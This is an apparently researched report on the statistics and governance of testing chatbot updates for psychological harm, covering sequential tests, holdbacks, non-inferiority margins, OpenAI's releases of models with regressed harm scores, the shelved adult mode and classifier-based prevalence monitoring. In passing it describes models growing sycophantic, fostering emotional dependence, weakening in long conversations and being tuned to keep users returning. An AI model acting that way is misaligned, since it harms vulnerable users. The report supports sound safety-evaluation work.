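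The threshold of 20 keeps the risk of a false alarm at or below 5%, however often anyone looks. The ratio starts at 1, and if the versions are equally safe, it stays at 1 on average. It is like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt, and who has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a simulated survey experiment with no real effect, in which the researchers checked the results after every 10 respondents. Ordinary tests produced far too many false alarms, while the rate for a sequential test stayed below 5%.

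This freedom costs precision. Uber's version of the test uses the following margin of error:

√[ V(V + τ)/τ × (−2 ln 0.05 − ln(V/(V + τ))) ]

V is the variance of the measured difference, and τ describes how large a difference the designers expect. With the best choice of τ, the margin is about 3.0 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a single check, so matching the precision of a single check would take about 2.4 times as many users. Ten checks planned in advance need fewer users, since Pocock's threshold corresponds to about 2.6 standard errors. Either method still detects large effects early, and these most need a quick response.

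A sequential test does not correct for miscounted cases. A man in a manic episode might send 40 messages that a classifier flags, and if software treats them as 40 independent cases, he alone can set off an alarm. Zhao and colleagues at Uber found that ignoring such links between observations pushed the false alarm rate above 5% even with a sequential test, and they corrected for it by calculating the variance across groups of users. For rare harms, the simplest method is to count each affected person once.

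### Harms that take months to appear

Adding users to a test can't make up for ending it too soon. Suppose a new version makes people dependent, but only after two months of nightly conversations. A one-week test with 100,000 people on the new version and 100,000 on the old one would find almost no difference in dependence. Using 100 million people in each group would bring the measured difference even closer to zero, which might make the company more confident that the update is safe.

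For almost all of LinkedIn's measures, a test on 10% of users for one week is more precise than a test on 5% for two weeks, although most of the staff Xu and colleagues asked thought the longer test was more likely to give a significant result. The larger, shorter test is a good choice for effects that appear immediately, but it would be a bad choice for emotional reliance, given that Kirk and colleagues found that sadness at the end of conversations with a warm chatbot grew over four weeks.

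A company can study slow effects by keeping a random holdback group on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one. LinkedIn sometimes does this with about 5% of users for more than a month. The percentage can be smaller for a chatbot with many users. If the company measures the new version in a very large number of people, a holdback group of about 131,000 is enough to detect the rise from 0.15% to 0.18%, because nearly all the uncertainty then comes from the holdback group.

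Holdbacks have several drawbacks:

- **Updates overlap.** If the company releases two more updates within two months, the comparison covers all three, and staff can't say which one caused a change. It could still have exposed the gradual growth of sycophancy in early 2025.
- **People leave.** Staff should count everyone in the group to which software first assigned them and try to follow up those who quit.
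- **The old version may be the dangerous one.** After OpenAI's October 2025 update did so much better on the hard mental health test, keeping people on the earlier version for months to measure slow effects would have been hard to defend.

A holdback group also has to stay on its version long enough to be useful, which conflicts with a company's wish to retire old models. If a company replaces every version within six weeks, it will never directly observe how using one version for two months affects people.

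### New users, habitual users and people at risk

The length of a test also determines who is in it. Suppose half of all users open the chatbot every day and half open it once a week. On any one day, about 88% of the people using it are daily users, but over a full week the two groups are equally represented. Xu and colleagues therefore warn that one-day results lean toward heavy users.

Habitual users may also react to the change itself. A woman who has talked to the same chatbot every evening for a year may be upset when its manner changes, even if the new version would be better for her. Her distress matters, but it may fade within weeks, and it is weak evidence of how the new version affects people who never used the old one. New users won't miss the old version, but they also lack an established habit and the long history and stored memories that can make a chatbot behave worse. Staff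 should therefore report results for both groups, sorting people by how much they used the chatbot before the test.

Comparing the whole range of outcomes in two groups of users, including the extremes, can reveal harm that an average conceals. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) presents a method for doing this from the video service Netflix, using the example of the delay before a film starts. A little extra delay hardly bothers viewers with a fast connection, but it may drive away those who already wait a long time. A chatbot company could compare users' loneliness scores in the same way.

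If the company can identify a vulnerable group in advance, it needs far fewer users to detect a harm to that group. In a hypothetical example, 1% of users are vulnerable, and an update doubles their rate of serious episodes from 1% to 2%, while everyone else's rate stays at 0.1%. The overall rate rises by only 9%, from 0.109% to 0.119%, and detecting that takes about 1.8 million users in each arm of the trial. If the trial compares only vulnerable users, 2,300 in each arm are enough, and a random sample of about 230,000 users would contain that many.

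It is hard to know who these users are. People may not want a company to infer from their conversations that they have a mental illness, and the inference will often be wrong. Staff might also be tempted to keep checking groups until one shows a difference. With 20 independent groups and a 5% significance threshold, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so staff should choose a few groups beforehand.

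Keeping vulnerable people out of the first stages protects them from obvious faults, but excluding them from the whole test only delays their exposure until full release, when nobody is comparing their results with a control group.

### Testing on people who haven't agreed to it

People in an A/B test usually don't know they are in one. They may have accepted terms of service that allow testing, but nobody has told them that this week's chatbot may agree with them more. This hardly matters when the test is of a new button color, but it matters more when the possible harm is a delusion, because the affected person may be the last to recognize it.

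The usual reply is that a full release is also an experiment on users, but without a comparison group. Zhao and colleagues at Uber consider it improper to release a feature to everyone at once, partly because problems are then hard to trace to their cause. A full release also harms more people if the update is bad. If an update doubles a weekly harm from 1 to 2 in 100,000, a week-long test with 2.35 million people on the new version would cause about 24 additional cases. Releasing it to 1.2 billion people would cause 12,000 additional cases every week until somebody noticed.

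But besides testing the update or releasing it to everyone at once, the company could fix it or drop it. A test is hard to justify when staff already have good reason to think a version is harmful. The case for a test also depends on the test measuring harm. OpenAI's A/B tests of the April 2025 update lacked the right signals for sycophancy, so the people in them bore a risk without helping to reveal it. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that choosing updates through such tests implicitly trains models to keep people coming back. If so, users are taking part in an experiment that may work against their interests.

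Asking everyone for specific consent would solve the ethical problem but weaken the test. People who agree will differ from those who refuse. Someone who suspects that the chatbot is watching him, for instance, might well refuse. People who know that staff are looking for signs of dependence may also write differently. A reasonable compromise would be to give users a clear general notice and an easy way to opt out of experiments, and to ask for specific consent to anything riskier than the company would release to everyone. Kirk and colleagues, for example, recruited volunteers for their trial of unusually warm and cold chatbots.

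Users who haven't given specific consent also need someone to look after their interests during the test. For medical trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends that, ideally, an independent committee review the results as they come in. A chatbot company could give a similar committee access to the harm data and the authority to stop a test, so the decision doesn't rest with the team whose update is doing well on every other measure.

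## Deciding to ship, delay or cancel

Developers often have to decide whether to release an update when its test results conflict. Between November 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI released three updates to ChatGPT's everyday models that had scored worse than their predecessors on at least one test of psychological harm. In the same period, it planned and then shelved a feature for erotic chats.

### Three updates released with worse scores

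Subtracting a score from 1 gives the failure rate, meaning the share of test replies that broke OpenAI's policy.

| Release | Test | Score, old and new | Failure rate, old and new | Live experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Mental health, fixed conversations | 0.944, 0.883 | 5.6%, 11.7% | Slightly better, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Emotional reliance, fixed conversations | 0.986, 0.945 | 1.4%, 5.5% | Slightly worse, low confidence |
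| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Emotional reliance, simulated users | 0.987, 0.965 | 1.3%, 3.5% | No increase observed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Self-harm, simulated users | 0.967, 0.901 | 3.3%, 9.9% | No increase observed |

OpenAI presented GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational and better at following instructions. It called both of the model's declines slight, but the four-point drop on the reliance test meant that failures almost quadrupled. The company pointed out that the new model still did far better than the August 2025 version. Some other scores had also improved, including the score for resisting attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, which rose from 0.850 to 0.976. OpenAI released the model and said it might send some sensitive conversations to a safer one if later measurements showed a need.

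For mental health, results on the hard test got worse while the live measurement got slightly better. For emotional reliance, both got worse, though the A/B test result was uncertain. After withdrawing HH six months earlier, OpenAI had promised to block launches over indirect signals even when A/B tests looked good. It launched this update anyway, and didn't publish how large a decline would have stopped the release.

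OpenAI reported that the regression in emotional reliance with GPT-5.5 Instant was not statistically significant, but later scores suggest that it was real. The version launched on May 5 scored 0.965, compared with 0.987 for the previous model and 0.988 and 0.989 for two further updates to GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the hardest case to judge because OpenAI's self-harm tests gave conflicting results. Compared with the June version, Sol's score was almost unchanged on the fixed conversations (0.937 to 0.934), slightly lower on messages with images (0.938 to 0.923) and slightly higher on the test for users under 18 (0.977 to 0.987). Only the test with simulated users showed a significant decline. It was also the only one of these tests in which the conversation develops in response to the model, and OpenAI had known since 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.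 The reassuring results from the three short tests therefore don't cancel out this decline.

OpenAI described Sol as "largely comparable" to the June version on the other two tests with simulated users, although the failure rate for emotional reliance rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, a larger relative increase than for self-harm. The company also didn't comment on the fall in the self-harm score of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller model, to 0.911. Luna matters at least as much as Sol, since paying subscribers got Sol and most people use ChatGPT for free.

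### What the failure rates mean for real users

The 9.9% failure rate comes from deliberately hard simulated conversations, and OpenAI tested the model without the filters and other safeguards used in the product. The rate therefore doesn't mean that one in ten people who mention suicide to ChatGPT gets a dangerous reply.

The mental health test for GPT-5.1 allows a rough estimate of the worst case. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so if each sent ten messages a week, about 800,000 messages would show such signs. If all of them were as difficult as those in the test, the old version would give about 45,000 bad replies a week and the new one about 94,000. Most real messages are easier, so the true numbers were probably much lower. Based on the live measurement, the number of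 bad replies may even have fallen with the new version.

For GPT-5.6, the question is whether a tripled failure rate on the hard test fits with no visible increase in real use. It easily could. OpenAI's researchers had found 3.7 unsafe replies about self-harm per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. Suppose the rate just before the August update was the same and that a tenth of those bad replies came from conversations as hard as the simulated ones. If failures tripled there and stayed the same everywhere else, the overall rate would rise by only a fifth:

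3.7 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 3) = 4.4 per 100,000

An experiment would need about 12 million replies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. OpenAI didn't publish the size of its experiment, so outsiders can't tell whether it could have found the problem. With 1.2 billion users each receiving ten replies a week, the rise would add almost 90,000 bad replies every week, mostly to people in long and difficult conversations about suicide.

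The live result could also be right, if real people rarely behave like the simulated users. OpenAI had already promised to investigate the same kind of discrepancy in May, when it released GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's system cards *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the latter for GPT-6.1 Terra, list another test, MentalHealthBench, alongside the simulated users. Another independent test may help settle such disagreements if staff decide beforehand which result will count.

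### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show safety

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. In a small test, chance often produces large differences, so even a serious decline may not be statistically significant.

For its fixed tests, OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which suits two versions that answer the same conversations. It counts only the conversations in which one version passes and the other fails. Suppose there are 12 of these, and the new version fails in 9. If the versions were equally safe, each of the 12 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would occur about 15% of the time. The usual limit is 5%, so the result isn't significant, although the new version failed three times as often where the two differed. If there were four times as many conversations and each version failed at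 the same rate, the split would be 36 to 12, which would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

Spotify avoids this problem by testing its guardrail metrics for non-inferiority. An update passes only if the data rule out a decline as large as a margin set in advance. This method works equally well for offline tests.

The emotional reliance scores for GPT-5.5 Instant make a good example, though the margin and test sizes here are invented. The old version failed in 1.3% of cases and the new one in 3.5%, a rise of 2.2 percentage points. Suppose the company had set a margin of 1 point and tested each version on one reply in each of 300 separate conversations. Treating the two sets as independent, the 95% margin of error is:

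1.96 × √[(0.013 × 0.987 + 0.035 × 0.965) / 300] = 0.024, or 2.4 points

The true change could therefore plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 4.6. Because that range includes zero, the company could correctly report that the regression was "not statistically significant". But the range extends far beyond the 1-point margin, so the test hasn't shown that the update is acceptable. The first two rows of the table use the GPT-5.5 scores, and the last two use invented ones.

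| Replies per version | Failure rate, old and new | Plausible change, in points | Significantly worse? | Within the 1-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.3%, 3.5% | −0.2 to +4.6 | No | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 1.3%, 3.5% | +1.3 to +3.1 | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 1.3%, 1.5% | −0.5 to +0.9 | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 1.3%, 1.7% | +0.2 to +0.6 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the new version is almost certainly worse, but by less than the company had agreed to accept. Whether a regression is statistically significant therefore doesn't by itself determine whether to ship. For a margin of 1 point and a failure rate of 1.3%, the company needs about 2,000 independent replies per version to have an 80% chance of passing an update that is no worse. An offline test of that size is cheap. But replies from the same conversation tend to fail together, so 2,000 replies from 100 conversations would not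 be enough.

Choosing the margin is both a moral and a statistical decision. With 1.2 billion weekly users, even a limit of 0.03 percentage points on the rise in users who show signs of emotional reliance allows up to 360,000 more people to show them. Staff should calculate that number before they approve the margin.

Small declines can still add up, as they may have done before HH. If each of five updates adds 0.9 points to a failure rate that starts at 1.3%, every update can pass a 1-point margin and the rate still reaches 5.8%. Comparing each update with the best earlier version as well prevents this. The choice of comparison greatly affected how safe GPT-5.6 Sol looked. Its self-harm score of 0.901 was well below the June version's 0.967, but above the original GPT-5.5 Instant's 0.839 and GPT-5.3 Instant's 0.816. Someone who wanted to launch Sol could truthfully say that it was safer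 than almost every earlier version, even though the June version had shown that a much better score was achievable.

### The case for shipping

Holding back an update can also hurt people. A company that rejects every update with a regression will keep its users on older models, which are often worse. Transluce, an independent research group, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 model variants released from May 2024 to July 2026 by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It found that newer models responded significantly better to people in obvious crisis, but still sometimes responded poorly in less clear cases, such as role-play or creative writing about suicide.

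OpenAI found, for example, that its July 2026 voice model, GPT-Live-1, scored 0.98 for self-harm on difficult synthetic prompts, while the voice model it replaced scored 0.72 (higher is better). Scores rose from 0.57 to 0.84 for mental health and from 0.72 to 0.91 for emotional reliance. Delaying the release by a month to look for some small regression would have left voice users with a much worse model.

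GPT-5.6 Sol also brought large gains. It made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on OpenAI's difficult prompts, including medical, legal and financial ones. It scored 54.0 on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, compared with 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant. Wrong medical advice can also kill people, so the release decision should consider these gains alongside the self-harm score. But the GPT-5.5 health scores OpenAI used are identical to those it published in May. They evidently describe the original version, while the self-harm regression is relative to the June update. A fair comparison would use the June version for both health and self-harm.

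Even with the right comparison, someone has to decide how much one kind of harm counts against another. Suppose an update prevents 40,000 wrong medical answers a week but adds 400 bad replies to suicidal people. The update does more good than harm only if one of those bad replies is less harmful than 100 wrong medical answers. Reasonable people will disagree about the number, and many will dislike having to name one, but a company that releases the update has implicitly made that judgment.

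The company can sometimes avoid the trade-off by releasing the new model for most purposes and sending conversations about self-harm to the older one, much as OpenAI suggested for GPT-5.1. This works only if a classifier detects those conversations early enough and the company keeps the older model in service.

System-level safeguards, such as filters, can also make up for a weakness in the model. Both GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol got significantly worse at refusing prohibited sexual content, but OpenAI said an additional safeguard was meant to stop graphic material from reaching users. It mentioned no such safeguard when discussing Sol's self-harm regression.

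A company that releases a weaker model, expecting a safeguard to catch its mistakes, should first check that the safeguard works in the product. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a special mode for teenagers. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but some protections got worse with the new mode. And when the testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, no alerts reached the parents' side.

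### Why OpenAI shelved "adult mode"

In October 2025, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, in line with a principle to "treat adult users like adults". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, he hadn't told his staff beforehand. Hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts to advise it on users' wellbeing.

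When OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, its members unanimously opposed it. They argued that erotic chats could foster unhealthy dependence and that minors would find ways to access them. One member, referring to people who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that the company could end up with a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead. Some employees' worries included compulsive use, a drift toward increasingly extreme content and chats replacing real relationships.

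OpenAI planned to keep minors out with software that estimates a user's age. At times this software classified about 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that would have left the feature open to as many as 12 million of them. A stricter setting would have misclassified more adults as minors. If it had wrongly flagged even 5% of 800 million adults, 40 million people would have had to prove their age.

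The launch slipped from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. In early March OpenAI postponed it without a new date, and later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on Financial Times reporting, also reports that training data with sexual content led the models to produce illegal scenarios that engineers found difficult to filter out. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". At least eight lawsuits already alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. OpenAI said it would do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

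OpenAI's planned adult mode for ChatGPT still had no launch date in early September, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content. OpenAI had said in March that the feature was still coming, so it has postponed adult mode without formally canceling it.

OpenAI continued with adult mode for about two months after the council unanimously objected, and shelved it only once engineering problems, investors' doubts and legal risk had added to the objection. The Next Web suggests that the investors may have been decisive. Adult mode was also easier to stop than a model update. Nobody had it yet, so shelving it took nothing away from users, while holding back GPT-5.6 would have meant giving up better answers on health and many other subjects.

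OpenAI held adult mode to a stricter standard of proof than GPT-5.1 Instant. It decided to study how erotic chats affect attachment before offering them, but it released GPT-5.1 Instant with worse scores for emotional reliance and planned to learn more afterwards. Adult mode would have reached only the adults who chose it, whereas a default model reaches nearly all users.

OpenAI has also held back a model for other reasons. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company withdrew the planned release of GPT-6.1 in September 2026. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.1 Terra about four weeks later. A delay of a few weeks is evidently possible even under heavy competition.

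### Who decides, and under what pressure

OpenAI lists the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee and the Deployment Safety Board under internal governance. The company's rules are most explicit about catastrophic risks. Its Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and a model that reaches the High level must have certain safeguards. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and applied those safeguards. It reported no comparable level for psychological harm that would automatically require action.

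A review board is useful only if nobody can go around it. In May 2026, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that Altman had once wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no. This is one person's account of a private conversation, and she had fallen out with Altman. A company can guard against such disputes by requiring the board's written approval before engineers can start a rollout.

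The outside council has less power than an internal board. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the members' role as advising, asking questions and helping to define healthy interactions, and states, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The company should arguably keep the final decision, since outside advisers who meet occasionally can't review an update every few weeks, and executives might blame a council with a veto for their own choices. But the council's advice offers little protection if the company can ignore it without responding. A compromise would be to require executives to answer a unanimous objection in writing, and to let the council publish the objection if they release the update anyway.

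The people who make these decisions are also under commercial pressure. In October 2025, the same month OpenAI made its default model much safer for people in distress, its executives declared a "code orange". According to Gizmodo's summary of an investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the executives told staff that ChatGPT faced intense competition and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. They set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. On November 12, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which was more conversational but scored lower on mental health and emotional reliance.

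The timing doesn't prove that the goal caused the regression. OpenAI must have begun work on GPT-5.1 well before its release, and a chatbot that people find cold can fail them too. But the goal conflicted directly with the safety measure, because someone who comes back every night out of dependence on the chatbot counts toward the growth target. The pressure continued in December, when Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. Newsday reported that OpenAI was making no profit at the time and had taken on more than $1 trillion in financial commitments. The person who can stop a release should therefore not be the one who has to meet the growth target.

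### A model decision record

A written record makes it harder to change the margin after the results arrive or to forget an objection. It also gives the people monitoring the update a list of what to watch. The example below is for an invented company with 100 million weekly users. Staff fill in the first four rows before they see any test results.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Update | A warmer default model |
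| Expected benefit | 30% fewer errors in answers to medical questions |
| Compared with | The current version, and the best earlier version on each harm test |
| Margins, fixed on March 2 | Test failures: at most 1 percentage point higher for emotional reliance and for self-harm. Live: at most 0.03 points more users with signs of reliance, which is 30,000 people |
| Emotional reliance, 2,000 independent replies per version | Failures rose from 1.3% to 1.5%. Plausible change: −0.5 to +0.9 points. Within the margin |
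| Self-harm, 1,000 independent replies per version | Failures rose from 3.3% to 4.5%. Plausible change: −0.5 to +2.9 points. Not significant, but not within the margin either |
| Live test, 300,000 users per group for a week | 0.15% showed signs of reliance in both groups. Plausible change: −0.02 to +0.02 points. Within the margin, but too short to show slow effects |
| Safeguards the decision relies on | A crisis-line message. It appeared in 46 of 50 test chats on March 12; engineers are looking into the other four |
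| Objections, in the objectors' words | Two clinicians: "It comforts people so well that it forgets to ask whether they are safe." |
| Decision on March 16 | Delay. Keep everyone on the current version and repeat the self-harm test with 5,000 independent replies per version |
| Who decided | The head of safety, who has no growth target. The head of product disagreed and may appeal in writing to the board |
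| What would change the decision | If the larger test puts self-harm within the margin and the clinicians withdraw their objection, release to 1% of users. If it shows a rise of more than 1 point, retrain the model |
| Next review | March 30, by the same people |

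## Monitoring conversations after release

After a full release, staff no longer have two equal groups to compare, unless they kept a holdback group on the old version. But they have far more data. Among 1.2 billion weekly users, a harm that affects one in 100,000 affects 12,000 people a week. Their conversations are hard to find among billions of messages that have nothing to do with mental health.

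### How a company estimates prevalence

Prevalence is the share of users or messages that show a given sign in a given period. The most direct way to measure it would be to pick users at random and have clinicians read everything they wrote that week. For a sign that appears in 0.07% of users, the clinicians would have to read the chats of about 269,000 people to get within 0.01 percentage points of the true figure. Companies therefore let software do most of the reading:

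1. **Define the sign.** Clinicians help to write a guide that separates, for example, a delusion from a religious belief or a short story.
2. **Sample.** Staff draw a random sample of users or conversations from the period.
3. **Classify.** A classifier labels everything in the sample.
4. **Check.** People read some of the flagged conversations and some of the others, ideally without knowing which are which.
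5. **Estimate.** Staff use these checks to correct the classifier's count.
6. **Compare.** They repeat the process for each new version, with the same guide and the same classifier.

The result depends on whether staff count users or messages, and over what period. If 0.07% of users show a sign each week, the figure for the whole year is 0.07% when they are always the same people and about 3.6% when they are different people every week.

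### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show each of three signs. The Decoder converted these shares into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
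| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users includes only people with explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some people appear in more than one row, so the total number of people is between 1.2 million and just under 3 million.

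These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Someone may have been manic for days before opening the app, and OpenAI points out that such symptoms exist in every society. The figures also don't rule out that ChatGPT is making some people who were already ill worse.

OpenAI called the estimates an initial analysis and warned that they could change substantially as its definitions, methods and users changed. Because the signs are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimates a lot. The company didn't publish its sample size, its classifiers' error rates or a margin of error, so outsiders can't rule out that the 0.07% is really 0.03% or 0.2%.

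OpenAI also estimated that, in real use, the October update reduced replies that broke its guidelines by 65% in difficult mental health conversations and by about 80% for emotional reliance, compared with the August version. It reported a 65% reduction for suicide and self-harm too, but credited this to additional safeguards as well as the new model. OpenAI gave no rates from before the update, so readers can't work out how many such replies remained.

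OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave no new estimates of prevalence. If the earlier estimated shares had stayed the same as ChatGPT grew to 1.2 billion users, about 840,000 people a week would now show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.8 million would show signs of suicidal planning. That is a big assumption, because both the user base and the model have changed.

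Anthropic has studied conversations with its chatbot Claude using software that summarizes and groups them, so analysts see patterns instead of individual chats. In *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), the company found that 2.9% of conversations were emotional, such as coaching, counseling or companionship. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment", meaning chats that could distort someone's view of reality or lead them to judge or act against their own values. The potential for disempowerment was severe in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but the rate was higher in conversations about relationships. Conversations with this potential became more common over time, and users rated them more favorably than others. Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted users and messages,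 so the figures don't show which chatbot is safer.

### Why most flags are false alarms

A classifier's sensitivity is its detection rate, and its specificity is the share of people without the sign whom it leaves alone. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity sounds good. Suppose it examines a million users, of whom 0.07%, or 700, show signs of psychosis or mania:

- It flags 630 of the 700 and misses 70.
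- It also flags 1% of the other 999,300 users, which is 9,993 people.

Of the 10,623 people the classifier flags, only 630 (about 6%) show the signs. False alarms far outnumber real cases because real cases are rare, as with the grading model in ordinary conversations. OpenAI compares this with testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false alarms because a stricter classifier would miss too many real cases.

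The table shows how much depends on specificity if sensitivity stays at 90%.

| Specificity | Flags per million users at 0.07% prevalence | Share of flags that are right at 0.07% | Share that are right at 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,623 | 6% | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1,629 | 39% | 57% |
| 99.99% | 730 | 86% | 93% |

### Correcting a count

If staff know the classifier's error rates, they can estimate prevalence despite false alarms, using the same correction as for a grading model in an offline test. The classifier flags 1.0623% of users, so the corrected figure is (1.0623 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 0.07%.

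When a sign is rare, however, a small error in the false alarm rate makes this correction unreliable. If the true false alarm rate were 0.95% instead of 1%, the correct estimate would be 0.126%, and if it were 1.05%, the correct estimate would be 0.014%. To measure the false alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to read the chats of almost 4 million healthy users, which defeats the purpose of having a classifier.

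Checking the flags themselves is better. Suppose reviewers read the chats of 2,000 of the 10,623 flagged users and confirm 119 cases. That implies about 630 real cases among all flagged users, with a margin of error of 110. The reviewers also read the chats of 10,000 users whom the classifier didn't flag and find no cases. By the rule of three, the classifier could still have missed up to about 300 people among the million users. The true prevalence is therefore probably between 0.05% and 0.10%. Staff can narrow this range by reading more of the conversations that the classifier almost flagged, since most of the missed cases are likely to be there.

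The reviewers make mistakes too. When OpenAI's clinicians judged whether replies in mental health conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If each reply had one right answer and clinicians erred independently, 74% agreement would mean each was wrong about 15% of the time. Reviewers with that error rate would confirm around 380 of the 2,000 flagged users instead of 119, which would triple the estimate. Most false alarms are probably easier to recognize than the replies OpenAI chose for its clinicians, so the actual overestimate should be smaller. Having two people read each conversation would reduce it further.

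When staff compare versions, errors that stay the same largely cancel out, but false alarms still make any change look proportionally smaller. If the true prevalence doubled from 0.07% to 0.14%, the share of users flagged would rise by only 6%, and a small increase in false alarms could produce the same rise. Staff therefore need to check a fresh sample of flags for every version.

### Acting on a flag

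With the correction, the company can estimate that about 630 of the 10,623 flagged people show signs of psychosis or mania, but it can't identify which ones, as it would need to do before intervening.

Whether to act on such a weak signal depends on how much the action would harm people who are wrongly flagged. When 6% of flags are correct, there are about 16 false alarms for every real case, so an intervention does more good than harm only if it helps one ill person more than it hurts 16 others combined. A more careful reply easily meets this standard. A novelist whose character believes he is being followed loses little if the chatbot asks whether she is writing fiction, but calling the police to her home could do her much more harm.

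OpenAI's milder measures include sending sensitive conversations to a safer model and suggesting breaks in long sessions. Such measures need real-time classifiers, which OpenAI uses, whereas counting conversations can be done the following week.

For anything more intrusive, a second check helps a lot. If another classifier with the same error rates checked only the flagged users, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, 85% of the people it also flagged would be real cases. With 1.2 billion users, the two checks together would still wrongly flag about 120,000 people a week and miss 160,000 real cases. Two classifiers rarely make independent mistakes, because they will often misclassify the same story.

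A person can provide the second check. In May 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, which lets adult users name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user may need support. According to *When the Chat Window Watches Back*, a small team of trained employees reads the conversation when automated systems flag it as possibly about self-harm. The user has chosen the contact in advance, so a mistaken alert is less intrusive than a call to a stranger would be.

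Human review doesn't scale easily, though. The classifier in the example would flag almost 13 million of ChatGPT's users every week. At five minutes each, reading their chats would take more than 26,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at OpenAI that has to go through millions of messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content. A company can raise the classifier's threshold until its staff can handle the number of flags, but then the number of people in danger it overlooks depends on its budget.

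### Long and separate conversations

A classifier that reads one message at a time will miss a danger that is visible only in the user's earlier messages. Suppose a woman writes on Monday that her family would be better off without her, then starts a new chat on Thursday and asks about the dose of a common medicine. Thousands of people ask that question for ordinary reasons, and nothing in Thursday's chat distinguishes her from them.

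OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries for such cases. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short, factual notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In the example, a note from Monday could lead ChatGPT to withhold the dose and ask how the woman is doing. Clinicians advised on when to create a note and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

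OpenAI reported these improvements in safe replies from the May updates, on tests made up of difficult cases:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI didn't give the scores behind these percentages, which makes them hard to interpret. If "50%" is a relative increase, safe replies might have risen from 60% to 90%, which would cut failures by three quarters. They might also have risen from 40% to 60%, which would leave the model failing in two cases out of five.

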